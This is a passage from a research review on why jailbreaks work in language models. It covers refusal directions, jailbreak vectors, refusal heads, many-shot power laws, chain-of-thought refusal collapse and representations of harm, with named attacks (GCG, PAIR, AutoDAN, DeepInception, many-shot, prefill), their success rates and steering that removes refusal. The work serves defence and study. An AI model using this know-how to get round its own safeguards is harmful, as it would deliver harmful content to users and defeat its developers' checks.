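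Yu and colleagues checked whether restoration had damaged the models by running MMLU and MT-Bench, a test that scores open-ended answers out of 10. Scores changed little. Llama 3 went from 65.9% to 65.5% on MMLU and from 7.24 to 7.07 on MT-Bench, and Gemma's MT-Bench score rose from 6.60 to 6.74.

These scores are surprisingly good. MT-Bench questions are harmless, and Arditi and colleagues found that adding the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless instructions. Resetting every prompt to the harmful average should have a similar effect, and refusals would lower the MT-Bench score. According to the paper's text, the check used the restoration formula, but the table labels the results as ablation. Ablation would explain why the models kept answering. It is unclear whether restored models still answer harmless requests, which affects what restoration can prove about the cause of a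 jailbreak.

For the ablation, Yu and colleagues set the component to its average on harmless prompts instead of the usual zero, because that average is not close to zero in Llama 3 8B. In early tests, setting it to zero made the model noticeably worse. So for this model, a jailbreak that imitates a harmless prompt should lower the projection to the harmless average rather than to zero.

### Vectors that transfer between jailbreaks

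Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for a shared mechanism without assuming that it was refusal. They tested 26 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests on seven models. The jailbreaks included role-play characters, requests for an encyclopedia article, instructions not to refuse, requests split into pieces, and adversarial suffixes. Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen 1.5 14B and MPT 7B were fairly easy to jailbreak, while Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B resisted most of the attacks.

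For each type of jailbreak that worked on a model, Ball and colleagues built a "jailbreak vector". This is the average difference in activation between the jailbroken and plain versions of the same request, measured at the last token of the instruction in a middle layer. They used 282 pairs of prompts and left out requests that the model answered without a jailbreak. Yu and colleagues' mean shift is nearly the same quantity.

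The vectors from different types of jailbreak resembled each other. In the four easier models, their average cosine similarity ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. Activations in language models can be similar for reasons unrelated to jailbreaking, so Ball and colleagues added two controls: a vector from requests translated into Italian, which had failed as a jailbreak, and an unrelated vector for happiness. Both were much less similar to the successful jailbreak vectors. The Italian vector provides a little of the missing comparison with failed jailbreaks, but it compares different types of prompt rather than successes and failures of the same type.

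They then subtracted each vector from the activations at every token while the model processed jailbroken prompts of the same type and of other types. All of these prompts had worked before, so the attack success rate started at 100%. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length. For the last column of the table, they removed the part of each jailbreak vector that lies along a harmfulness direction before subtracting it.

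| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vectors | Jailbreak vectors without harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66.2% | 2.3% | 48.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 56.5% | 2.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 61.3% | 0.1% | 29.6% |
| MPT 7B | 71.4% | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80.3% | 0.0% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.3% | 2.5% | 35.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.2% | 14.1% | 35.4% |

(Attack success rate after subtraction, averaged over the vectors tested on each model. The two Llama 3 models have identical entries in the last column, down to the standard deviation, so one of them may be a copying error.)

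A vector from one type of jailbreak blocked the other types almost completely in most models. The vector from GCG's meaningless suffixes reduced the jailbreak success rate to 0% in both Vicuna models and Qwen, including for jailbreaks written in ordinary English. The Llama results are based on only 37 to 50 prompts per model, because few jailbreaks worked on those models.

Ball and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks use a shared mechanism. But the vectors would transfer even if the jailbreaks worked in different ways. If a GCG vector points away from refusal, subtracting it pushes the model towards refusal on any prompt. This could also stop a jailbreak that never affected the refusal signal. So transfer shows that the vectors share something that can restore refusal, but not that each jailbreak succeeded because of it.

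Adding the vectors to plain harmful requests tests more directly whether the shift itself can make a model comply. Ball and colleagues report that this caused jailbreaks substantially more often than adding a random vector did.

Subtracting the vectors also lowered MMLU accuracy, by up to 2.8 points in the Vicuna models and MPT, up to 5 points in the Llama models, and 16 points in Qwen. Qwen also had one of the best transfer results, and part of its near-perfect score could reflect its reduced capability, although Ball and colleagues say that it consistently refused.

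### How much harmfulness explains

Ball and colleagues call the direction they removed a harmfulness vector. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question into a harmless one with most of the same words, then took the difference in mean activations between the two sets at the last token of the instruction. Because the two sets of questions are so alike, the vector should depend less on style and topic than one computed from AdvBench and Alpaca. Like Arditi and colleagues' direction, the vector still mixes harmfulness with refusal, and adding it made the models refuse harmless questions.

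In every model except MPT, the jailbreak vectors pointed partly away from harmfulness. Successful jailbreaks also lowered the cosine similarity with the harmfulness vector at the end of the instruction, most strongly in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT. (As with Arditi and colleagues' suffix, a fall in cosine similarity could partly reflect longer activations.)

The size of the fall in this signal did not predict how well a jailbreak worked. "Distractors" and "poems" tended to produce the largest falls, but on Vicuna 13B they succeeded on 79.3% and 32.7% of requests, while a role-play character called AIM succeeded on 96.6%. On Qwen, another role-play character succeeded about 96% of the time with a fairly small fall. If jailbreaks worked only by lowering this signal, we would expect larger falls to go roughly with more success. A threshold might weaken the relation, since falling further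 past it would not help, but it would not easily explain why "poems" failed on two thirds of requests. However, the falls were measured only on successful examples, so the "poems" that failed might have lowered the signal much less.

The last column of the table gives better evidence that the harmfulness component matters. Removing this component made the vectors much less effective at blocking jailbreaks in six of the seven models. In Vicuna 13B, for example, the attack success rate after subtraction rose from 2.3% to 48.0%. But the rest of each vector still blocked more jailbreaks than a random vector in every model, by 17 to 65 percentage points. Removing harmfulness made the vectors only slightly less similar to each other.

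So the jailbreaks share something besides a lower harmfulness signal. It could be another mechanism, such as a stronger tendency to follow instructions, or a part of harmfulness that a single direction doesn't capture. Ball and colleagues consider both possible. This other factor accounts for nearly all of the effect in MPT, making that model the clearest exception to the suppression account in the study.

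### Refusal and agreement in the attention heads

A jailbreak could also work by strengthening a model's agreement signal while leaving its refusal signal unchanged. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) measured both signals, and *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) developed the analysis further. The two papers report the same measurements of attention heads, so the second is not an independent replication.

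They tested seven attacks on Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B, and Vicuna 7B and 13B. Three of the attacks, GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, also appear in Yu and colleagues' study. Of the other four, GPTFuzz generates variations of handwritten templates, DeepInception places the request inside layers of fiction, ReNeLLM rewrites it and puts it inside a task such as filling in a table, and CodeChameleon disguises it as a coding problem. The attacks succeeded on 22% to 45% of requests against the Llama models and 43% to 68% against the Vicuna models.

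For each attention head, He and colleagues measured how much its output $a$ directly favours a word of refusal over a word of agreement. If $w_{\text{refuse}}$ and $w_{\text{agree}}$ are the vectors that the model uses to score those two words as the next token, then

$$\text{refusal score} = a^{\top}w_{\text{refuse}} - a^{\top}w_{\text{agree}} .$$

In Llama 2 7B, the words were "Sorry" and "Sure". The refusal head, in layer 21, favoured "Sorry" most strongly on harmful requests, and the agreement head, in layer 26, favoured "Sure" most strongly on harmless ones. He et al. scaled the results so that the refusal head scores 1 on plain harmful requests and the agreement head scores 1 on harmless ones.

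| Prompt | Llama 2 7B: refusal head | Llama 2 7B: agreement head | Vicuna 7B: refusal head | Vicuna 7B: agreement head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.28 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
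| ReNeLLM | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| CodeChameleon | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

He et al. state that every attack weakens the refusal head and strengthens the agreement head. Their results support the claim about the agreement head better than the one about the refusal head. The agreement head's score rose in all 35 combinations of attack and model, though sometimes only slightly. The refusal head's score fell by more than 8% in 27 of them. In the other eight, it stayed within about 1% of its value on plain harmful requests, and in two of those it rose very slightly.

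The GCG result for Llama 2 7B is compatible with the suffix experiments, in which the heads that carry refusal wrote much less to the refusal direction, because the two measures are different. He et al. follow one late head and count only its direct effect on two output words. Yin et al. found that most of the heads that attacks weaken in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B are in the first four layers, where a head has little direct effect on the output. One late head can therefore score strongly even when the total projection onto the refusal direction is lower.

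The results for the MLPs are more mixed. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in layer 22 contributes most to agreement on harmless requests. Most of the attacks made its output favour refusal less, ReNeLLM most of all, but AutoDAN and GPTFuzz made it favour refusal more. These two attacks also barely strengthened the agreement head in that model, so the signals at the end of the prompt don't easily explain why they succeeded there.

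The order of events in the reply may explain some of it. In some successful attacks, the model first refuses and then answers anyway. He and colleagues followed one AutoDAN example token by token and found that the refusal head was strongly active while the model wrote its opening refusal, then weakened before the harmful content appeared. Measurements at the last prompt token would show a working refusal signal in such a case. Researchers would also have to follow the refusal direction through the reply to test the suppression account in these cases.

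He and colleagues also trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In Llama 2 7B, the probes were about 99% accurate from around layer 10. Among successful jailbreaks, they classified DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon prompts as safe at every layer, but AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as harmful by the final layers. Across prompts, the probability that a probe assigned to "safe" correlated with the change in the two heads (0.64 to 0.79, depending on the model). This suggests that the probes and the heads respond to related changes, but He and colleagues did not alter the heads to see whether the attacks would then fail. They also did not report separate results for failed attempts.

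### A common effect, but not a universal one

These studies support a weaker claim than the universal mechanism Yu and colleagues propose. In most of the models tested, successful jailbreaks of many kinds move activations away from refusal on average, and restoring the refusal signal usually stops them. The suffix result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to meaningless text. But the results for MPT 7B, the unchanged refusal heads and the replies that begin with a refusal suggest that some jailbreaks also depend on other changes, and a stronger agreement signal is plausibly one of them. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, and none of the three groups tested prefill attacks or many-shot prompts. Ball and colleagues say that prompts with many examples may work through a quite different process.

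## What happens in many-shot prompts and long contexts?

Many-shot prompts rely on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that lists English words with their French translations, which leads the model to translate the next English word into French. In a many-shot prompt, the pattern is compliance with harmful requests.

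A model's trained habit of refusing usually wins out over a few examples of compliance in the prompt, but a long run of them can outweigh it. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) found a similar effect outside safety, where many examples can override biases from a model's original training but a few cannot.

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) treats this competition as Bayesian updating. The model starts with low odds of producing harmful text, each harmful example raises the odds, and harmless examples lower them. In its simplest form, if example $i$ is $\lambda_i$ times as likely to come from a harmful assistant as from a safe one, then

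$$\text{odds after } n \text{ examples} = \text{odds before} \times \lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_n .$$

In tests on models that process both images and text, attacks succeeded more often when the prompt contained more harmful examples and when harmful examples made up a larger share of the total. This fits the theory, but almost any account of many-shot prompts would predict the same result.

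### The power law

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, measured how the number of examples changes the probability of a harmful answer. On Anthropic's Claude 2.0, the attack failed with five examples and worked consistently with 256. Across the tasks they tried, the average negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer followed a power law in the number of examples $n$:

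$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\big] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K .$$

A lower value means the answer is more likely. $C$ sets the starting level, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the value falls as the number of examples grows, and $K$ is the level it eventually approaches.

In this invented example, the harmful answer to a question is a single word, and $C$ = 8, $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $K$ = 0. Every fourfold increase in the number of examples then halves the negative log-likelihood. The last two columns show what happens if training doubles $C$ or halves $\alpha$.

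| Examples | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the harmful answer | Probability if $C$ = 16 | Probability if $\alpha$ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.35% |
| 16 | 2 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 1 | 36.8% | 13.5% | 5.9% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 60.7% | 36.8% | 13.5% |

If $C$ doubles, an attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same probability. If $\alpha$ is halved instead, reaching 36.8% takes 4,096 examples rather than 64. Early examples also raise the odds far more than later ones, so the Bayesian account can reproduce this curve only if each example counts for less than the one before.

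Anil and colleagues found that both ordinary safety training and training on many-shot prompts raised the starting level but left the exponent $\alpha$ largely unchanged. More training of this kind would therefore increase the number of examples the attack needs without stopping it. Ackerman and Panickssery replicated the power law on Llama 3.1 8B with up to 48 examples. But after they fine-tuned the model on many-shot prompts that end in an appropriate reply, the slope was close to zero or slightly positive on three of four test sets. Their training prompts held between 8 and 65 examples, while those of Anil and colleagues held at most ten, which may explain part of the difference.

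The law describes the probability of particular harmful answers, not how often the model gives one. Agarwal and colleagues warn that this kind of measure is a limited guide to how well in-context learning works in practice. In one test, Ackerman and Panickssery assumed that the company running the model strips the chat template's role markers from user input, so the attacker has to use imitations of them. Harmful answers still became more probable with more examples, but on three of the four test sets the jailbreaks stopped working, even with the longest prompts.

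The power law also describes only the model's output, so it is compatible with many internal mechanisms. Anil and colleagues found similar laws on harmless tasks, such as trivia and common-sense questions, and take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaks use the same mechanisms as other in-context learning. If so, the examples might work mainly by strengthening a pattern of compliance, and any fall in the refusal signal might be a side effect.

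They also found that examples drawn only from requests about discrimination did not make the model answer requests about deception, while examples from a wide range of other topics did. This does not fit easily with a simple version of the suppression account. If every compliant example lowered a general refusal signal by the same amount, the narrow set should have worked too.

### Activation drift

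In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before the same harmful request and recorded the activation at the last token in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They plotted the results using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. They used two such directions as axes, fitted to harmful and harmless prompts without examples, and then plotted the many-shot activations on the same axes.

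With one example, the activations lay in the region of the harmful prompts. They moved progressively closer to the harmless prompts with 2, 4 and 8 examples, and with 16 they formed a separate cluster on the harmless side. Chen and colleagues call this activation drift. It suggests that the examples have a cumulative effect, which fits the gradual rise in attack success better than a sudden change at some number of examples would.

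Their explanation is that reading harmful examples has nearly the same effect as fine-tuning on them. In fine-tuning, each example has a gradient $g_i$, which says how to change the weights to make the example's answer more likely, and the developer takes a small step of size $\eta$ along the average. Let $Z(x)$ be the activation for the request $x$, and let $J(x)$ describe how it responds to a small change in each weight. With $g_i$ defined as the gradient of the loss, the activation changes by approximately

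$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x)\,g_i .$$

The formula is a standard approximation for the effect of a small weight change, but the claim that examples in a prompt act like such a change is contested. Earlier work showed that simplified attention layers can carry out such updates, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation leaves out details of real models. The formula also divides by $N$, so it averages the examples instead of adding them up. If the examples are similar and the step size $\eta$ is fixed, 16 of them should produce about the same shift as one, which wouldn't explain the steady drift. For that, $\eta$ would have to grow with the number of examples. A direct test would fine-tune the model on the same examples and compare the resulting shift with the one the prompt produces.

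### A single refusal as a defence

If harmful examples push the activation one way, an example of a refusal should push it back. Chen and colleagues therefore added the same exchange to the end of every prompt, after the user's request. In it, an assistant refuses a harmful request. They tested this on HarmBench, using Llama Guard 3 to judge the replies. The success rate of many-shot prompts fell from 63.5% to 4.2% in Llama 3.1 and from 39.5% to 3.5% in Qwen 2.5. In the commercial models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell from about 10% to just over 4%.

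The attack's success depends heavily on where the refusal appears. In Llama 3.1, the attack still succeeded 58.0% of the time with the refusal at the start of the prompt and 42.5% with it in the middle. Anil and colleagues had also found that refusals at the start have little effect, lowering the success rate of a prompt with 205 harmful examples only from 61% to 54%. A theory in which the effects of the examples simply add up would not predict that order matters this much.

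The defence is also a weaker test of the theory than its results suggest. Chen and colleagues write that the added refusal moves the request's activation back to the harmful region. But text after the request, like an adversarial suffix, cannot change the activations at the request's own tokens. It can change only later activations, including the one at the end of the prompt, and Chen and colleagues do not show where those lie once the refusal is added.

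The model's own assessment of the request must still play a part, because if it simply copied the most recent exchange, it would refuse harmless requests as well. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, wrongful refusals in Llama 3.1 rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%. In all four models, the added refusal also reduced the success rate of two multi-turn escalation attacks to 0%. This is useful in a defence, but it suggests that the refusal does something more general than reverse the drift from many examples.

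### Is the drift a fall along the refusal direction?

The drift resembles the shifts that Yu et al. and Ball et al. measured for shorter attacks, but Chen et al. did not measure projection onto the refusal direction. Their first axis may lie close to a difference-in-means direction, because they fitted their axes to harmful and harmless prompts. They say the axes often align with the model's "safety vector", but do not report how closely. If the cosine similarity between the first axis and the refusal direction were 0.5, a movement of 4 along that axis would lower the projection by only 2.

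The plot also shows only two of the residual stream's thousands of dimensions. The examples might mainly reduce the activation's component along the refusal direction, or that reduction might be a small part of a larger change. Long prompts probably change the last activation regardless of their content, so the comparison also needs prompts with the same number of harmless examples.

The attack success rates are a reason to doubt that position on these axes determines the model's answer. With 16 examples, the activations in both models were already on the harmless side. Yet with 32 or more examples, the attack succeeded on at most 63.5% of HarmBench requests in Llama 3.1 and 39.5% in Qwen 2.5. The paper gives these figures for 32 examples in one place, and for 64 and 256 in another. Many requests evidently got no harmful answer even though the prompt contained more than enough examples to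 produce the drift.

No study appears to have tracked the refusal direction as the number of examples grows. Yin, Han and Li's study of attention heads included some many-shot prompts, but pooled them with other attacks. To fill this gap, a study would take the refusal direction from ordinary short prompts, then record the projection onto it at the last prompt token for each number of examples, along with how far the activations move in all other directions. It should report successful and failed attempts separately.

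The choice of layer would matter too. *HARC* (2026) found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal are distinct at some layers but collapse onto a single axis at others. Where they share an axis, a fall in the projection could mean either that the model no longer represents the request as harmful or that it has stopped refusing for another reason.

If a many-shot prompt lowers the activations' projection onto the refusal direction, a researcher could test whether the attack depends on that drop by restoring the projection while leaving the examples in the prompt. The researcher would have to maintain the restored projection throughout the reply, because the model can attend to the examples each time it generates a token.

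### When a long chain of thought comes before the answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This can put thousands of tokens between the request and the answer, so a refusal signal at the end of the prompt may have changed by the time the answer begins.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked this signal with a probe that estimates the probability of refusal from the activation at each token. In models with weak safety training, including several distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the estimated probability rose as the model read a harmful request and stayed high through most of the reasoning. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which are the fixed template text that closes the reasoning. Better-trained models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. When the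 researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often.

A small number of attention heads seem to cause much of the drop. Yin, Leong and colleagues measured how much each head raised or lowered the probe's score at the closing tokens, then switched off the 3% that lowered it most. The attack success rate fell below 10%. It had been between 19% and 38% in the two distilled models for which they give exact baselines. This is causal evidence that something suppresses refusal at the end of the reasoning.

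It is less clear whether the measured drop is along the refusal direction. The probe was trained to separate refusals of AdvBench requests from answers to everyday conversations, so it could respond to harmful subject matter as well as to refusal. It also uses activations from the last layer, where a direction may only track particular output words. Many of the test requests were harmful requests without any jailbreak, so the drop partly explains why weakly trained models comply with those.

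Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, measured the projection onto the refusal direction as reasoning grew from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. In the later layers of Qwen3 14B, it fell for harmful requests but stayed fairly stable for harmless ones. GPT-OSS 20B showed a similar pattern. This is the closest existing measurement to the one missing for many-shot prompts.

The written reasoning can also carry refusal. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refuses and steered the model away from refusal by subtracting a multiple of the refusal direction. They varied what happened to the chain of thought:

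| Chain of thought | Steering during the answer | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| Removed | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% |

Steering worked on fewer than half of the requests when the original reasoning was kept, and on nearly all when the model could rewrite it. The rewritten reasoning alone was enough for 48%, much as a compliant opening can lead a model to keep complying. There is no figure for a model with neither reasoning nor steering, so some of the rise from 39% to 70% may come from removing the reasoning.

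The experiment covers one model and edits its activations directly, so it does not show how a jailbreak prompt would act. But it does complicate the restoration test for reasoning models. If a jailbreak has already led the model to write compliant reasoning, resetting the projection onto the refusal direction just before the answer may not bring the refusal back, even if a drop in that projection led to the compliant reasoning.

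## Does a jailbroken model still recognise harm?

A jailbroken prompt may have a low projection onto the refusal direction for either of two reasons. The jailbreak may cause the model to represent the request as harmless, so it does not refuse. Alternatively, the model may still represent the request as harmful but not refuse as it usually would. The drops in projection that Arditi, Yu and their colleagues measured fit both explanations, because their refusal directions may also reflect harmfulness. Telling the explanations apart requires a measure of harmfulness that can stay high when the model complies.

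### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues built such a measure for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last template token before the reply. At either position, the model can draw on the whole request.

Harmfulness and refusal usually go together, so Zhao and colleagues studied the exceptions: harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle" options, which is a trading strategy. For each layer and position, they averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused, and those of harmless requests that it answered. They then scored each exception by which average it resembled more:

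$$s(x) = \cos\big(x,\ \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(x,\ \mu_{\text{answered harmless}}\big).$$

Answered harmful requests should have positive scores and refused harmless ones negative scores if activations group by harmfulness, and the reverse if they group by refusal.

In all three models, activations at the last request token mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last template token grouped by whether the model refused it. The grouping by refusal appeared in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama 2. The refused harmless requests were a demanding test because they came from XSTest and contain words such as "kill". At the last request token, their activations still lay closer to those of harmless requests.

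The harmfulness direction is the difference-in-means at the last request token, and the refusal direction is the difference-in-means at the last template token. In Llama 2, their average cosine similarity is about 0.1. For comparison, the average cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activations of new requests was 0.57 for requests the model refused and −0.14 for requests it answered.

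The low similarity is weak evidence on its own, because the two directions come from different tokens and might differ for that reason. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared two related directions at the same token, one tracking whether the model refuses and the other whether it approves or disapproves of a described act. Their cosine similarity was 0.10 in OLMo-3 7B, 0.08 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.32 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Activations at this token vary along so few dimensions that chance alone can produce a similarity of 0.4 or more, so none of these values exceeds chance, and the test could miss a moderate link.

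Removing the refusal direction gives stronger evidence. In OLMo-3, it lowered the refusal rate from 25% to 0% but changed the score on moral judgements by only 0.02.

### The reply-inversion task

Adding either of Zhao and colleagues' directions can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time at the best layer, and the refusal direction 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2. Since both can cause refusals, counting refusals does not show whether the two directions do different things.

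Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which recognising harm and refusing should lead to different words. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. A model that recognises harm should answer "Certainly" for a harmful request, although that word usually signals compliance, and "No" for a harmless one, although that word usually signals refusal.

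| Request | Change to the activations | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Harmless | Add refusal direction | No |
| Harmless | Subtract refusal direction | Certainly |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness direction | No |
| Harmful | Subtract refusal direction | Certainly |

The main results are from Qwen2, and Llama 3 behaved similarly. (The table shows the tendency in each case, since the size of the effect varied by layer.)

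In the fourth row, subtracting the refusal direction from a harmless request tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as though the direction controlled the tone of the reply whatever the question. If the direction represented harmfulness, the answer should have stayed at "No". But the harmfulness direction changed the answer as a change in the model's assessment of the request would.

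However, Zhao and colleagues applied the two directions to different tokens. They changed the harmfulness component only before the added question, but changed the refusal component across the whole prompt, including the template tokens. They did this because steering the request tokens alone with the refusal direction had almost no effect. Some of the contrast may therefore come from where they intervened. In a further test, they took directions from several token positions and applied each one only before the question. The direction from the last request token changed the answer most, which supports their interpretation.

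Harmfulness seems to be less uniform than refusal. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for different categories of harm in Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the equivalent figure for refusal was 0.89. Subtracting this category's own harmfulness direction made the model answer "No" to all the harmful requests in the category. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so for only 32% of them, and subtracting an average over all categories did so for 52%. A jailbroken prompt could therefore score low on a general harmfulness direction while the model still represents a particular kind of harm.

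### What different attacks change

Zhao and colleagues calculated both scores for three kinds of successful jailbreak. With adversarial suffixes and role-play templates, the refusal score was generally negative, but the harm score often stayed high. With persuasion attacks, the harm score was sometimes negative, which suggests that the model represented the rewritten request as harmless.

Used later as a detector, the harm score classed 91% to 100% of successful suffix prompts as harmful, depending on the model, but only 42% to 75% of persuasion prompts. For template attacks, the figure was 100% in both Llama models and 53.5% in Qwen2, so the result also depends on the model. The activation is read immediately before the chat template tokens, so the suffix could have changed it. The high suffix figures are therefore not just a result of reading the activation before the suffix begins.

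*HARC* found a similar difference between attacks in Llama 3.1 8B. DAN gives the model a persona, PAIR rewrites the request, and CodeAttack hides it in code. *HARC* measured harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the template tokens, then measured both again during the reply.

| Successful attack | Harmfulness before the reply | Refusal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
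|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Low | High |
| PAIR | Low | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low | Moderate |

DAN fits the second explanation, and CodeAttack fits the first. PAIR is a problem for the suppression account, because the refusal signal was present just before the model complied. Yu and colleagues found that successful PAIR prompts moved away from refusal on average, but they studied Llama 3 8B and measured at a different token.

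The last column suggests that models represent their own output as harmful even when they did not represent the request that way. This evidence is less secure because *HARC* plots each attack at the reply token where its signals peak, which favours high readings. *HARC* also derives its harmfulness direction for replies by comparing harmful text with harmless text, so the direction may partly track subject matter.

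The second explanation also fits attacks that leave the request unchanged. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, harm was still detectable in the model under prefill attacks, while refusal collapsed. Similarly, after Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance, the models began to answer new harmful requests, but their harm scores barely changed.

### How much the choice of token explains

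These results appear to conflict with the view that effective jailbreaks make requests seem less harmful to the model. Ball and colleagues, for instance, found that successful jailbreaks lower a harmfulness signal. Zhao and colleagues reply that many earlier studies read activations at the last template token, where activations group by whether the model refuses. At that token, a jailbroken request may look like a harmless one only because the model is about to answer both.

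This is a convincing reading of Arditi and colleagues' suffix experiment, which took its measurements at the last prompt token. The fall in cosine similarity shows that the refusal signal weakened, but it gives little evidence about whether the model still represented the harm.

It is less clear that the choice of token explains the other disagreements. Zhao and colleagues list both Ball and colleagues and Yu and colleagues as using the last template token. But Ball and colleagues describe their position as the last token of the instruction, and Yu and colleagues describe theirs as the last token of the user's turn. If Ball and colleagues' description is right, they measured harmfulness at about the same position as Zhao and colleagues.

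The choice of layer may explain some of the remaining difference. *HARC* found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B overlap most around layer 12 of 32 and least between layers 20 and 28. Ball and colleagues used a middle layer, where the two directions may be harder to tell apart.

Part of the disagreement also comes from differences between the attacks. Zhao and colleagues' persuasion prompts, and *HARC*'s PAIR and CodeAttack prompts, lowered the harm reading even at the end of the request. A study that averages over many attacks could therefore find a lower harm reading even if some of those attacks left it unchanged.

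### Separate features for harm and refusal

The studies so far compare whole directions. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, broke activations into smaller parts to test whether harm signals cause refusal signals. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set:

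$$x \approx b + \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad \text{with most } a_i = 0.$$

Each vector $v_i$ is a feature, and $a_i$ is how active it is. The autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B has about 33,000 features per layer. Yeo and colleagues also studied Gemma 2 2B. For both models, they used existing autoencoders trained on the base versions and checked that these worked on the chat versions.

To find features that matter for refusal, they took the ten in each layer most closely aligned with the refusal direction. Most refusals start with "I", so they estimated how much each feature affected the model's tendency to start its reply that way, and kept the 20 with the largest effect. Pushing these features below zero made the models give harmful answers.

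Yeo and colleagues then repeated the search for seven categories of harm. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. The researchers called these refusal features and treated those found in only some categories as harm features. Suppressing the refusal features caused more jailbreaks than suppressing the harm features, even the harm features for the category being tested.

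One experiment tested the link between the two groups by suppressing the harm features and measuring the refusal features at the closing template tokens. The control suppressed 100 times as many random features.

| Effect of suppression | Gemma: harm features | Gemma: random | Llama: harm features | Llama: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in refusal features | 48% | 5% | 51% | 19% |
| Fall in probability of "I" | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

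This is good evidence that the first group of features helps to activate the second. It is less certain that the first group represents harm. Yeo and colleagues chose all the features because they were close to the refusal direction, so some of the "harm" features might represent refusal of a particular kind of request. They also pushed the features to three times their normal strength in the opposite direction, a much larger change than removing them.

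Reblitz-Richardson found a similar link in OLMo-3 without an autoencoder, by copying parts of the activation between 42 matched pairs of requests. Copying a single harm direction affected refusal about as much as copying a broader set of moral directions that included it, whereas the effect on moral judgement grew with the size of the set. This makes harmfulness a more likely input to refusal in OLMo-3 than moral content in general, though Llama 3.1 8B seemed to use broader moral content.

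Unlike Yu and colleagues, Yeo and colleagues also compared successful and failed jailbreaks. They used WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests reworded to look harmless, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one as an openly harmful request. They kept the requests that the model refused in open form, and measured how much less active the features were in the disguised version.

| Disguised request | Gemma: refusal features | Gemma: harm features | Llama: refusal features | Llama: harm features |
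|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answered | −73% | −49% | −40% | −10% |
| Model refused | −18% | −30% | −10% | −5% |

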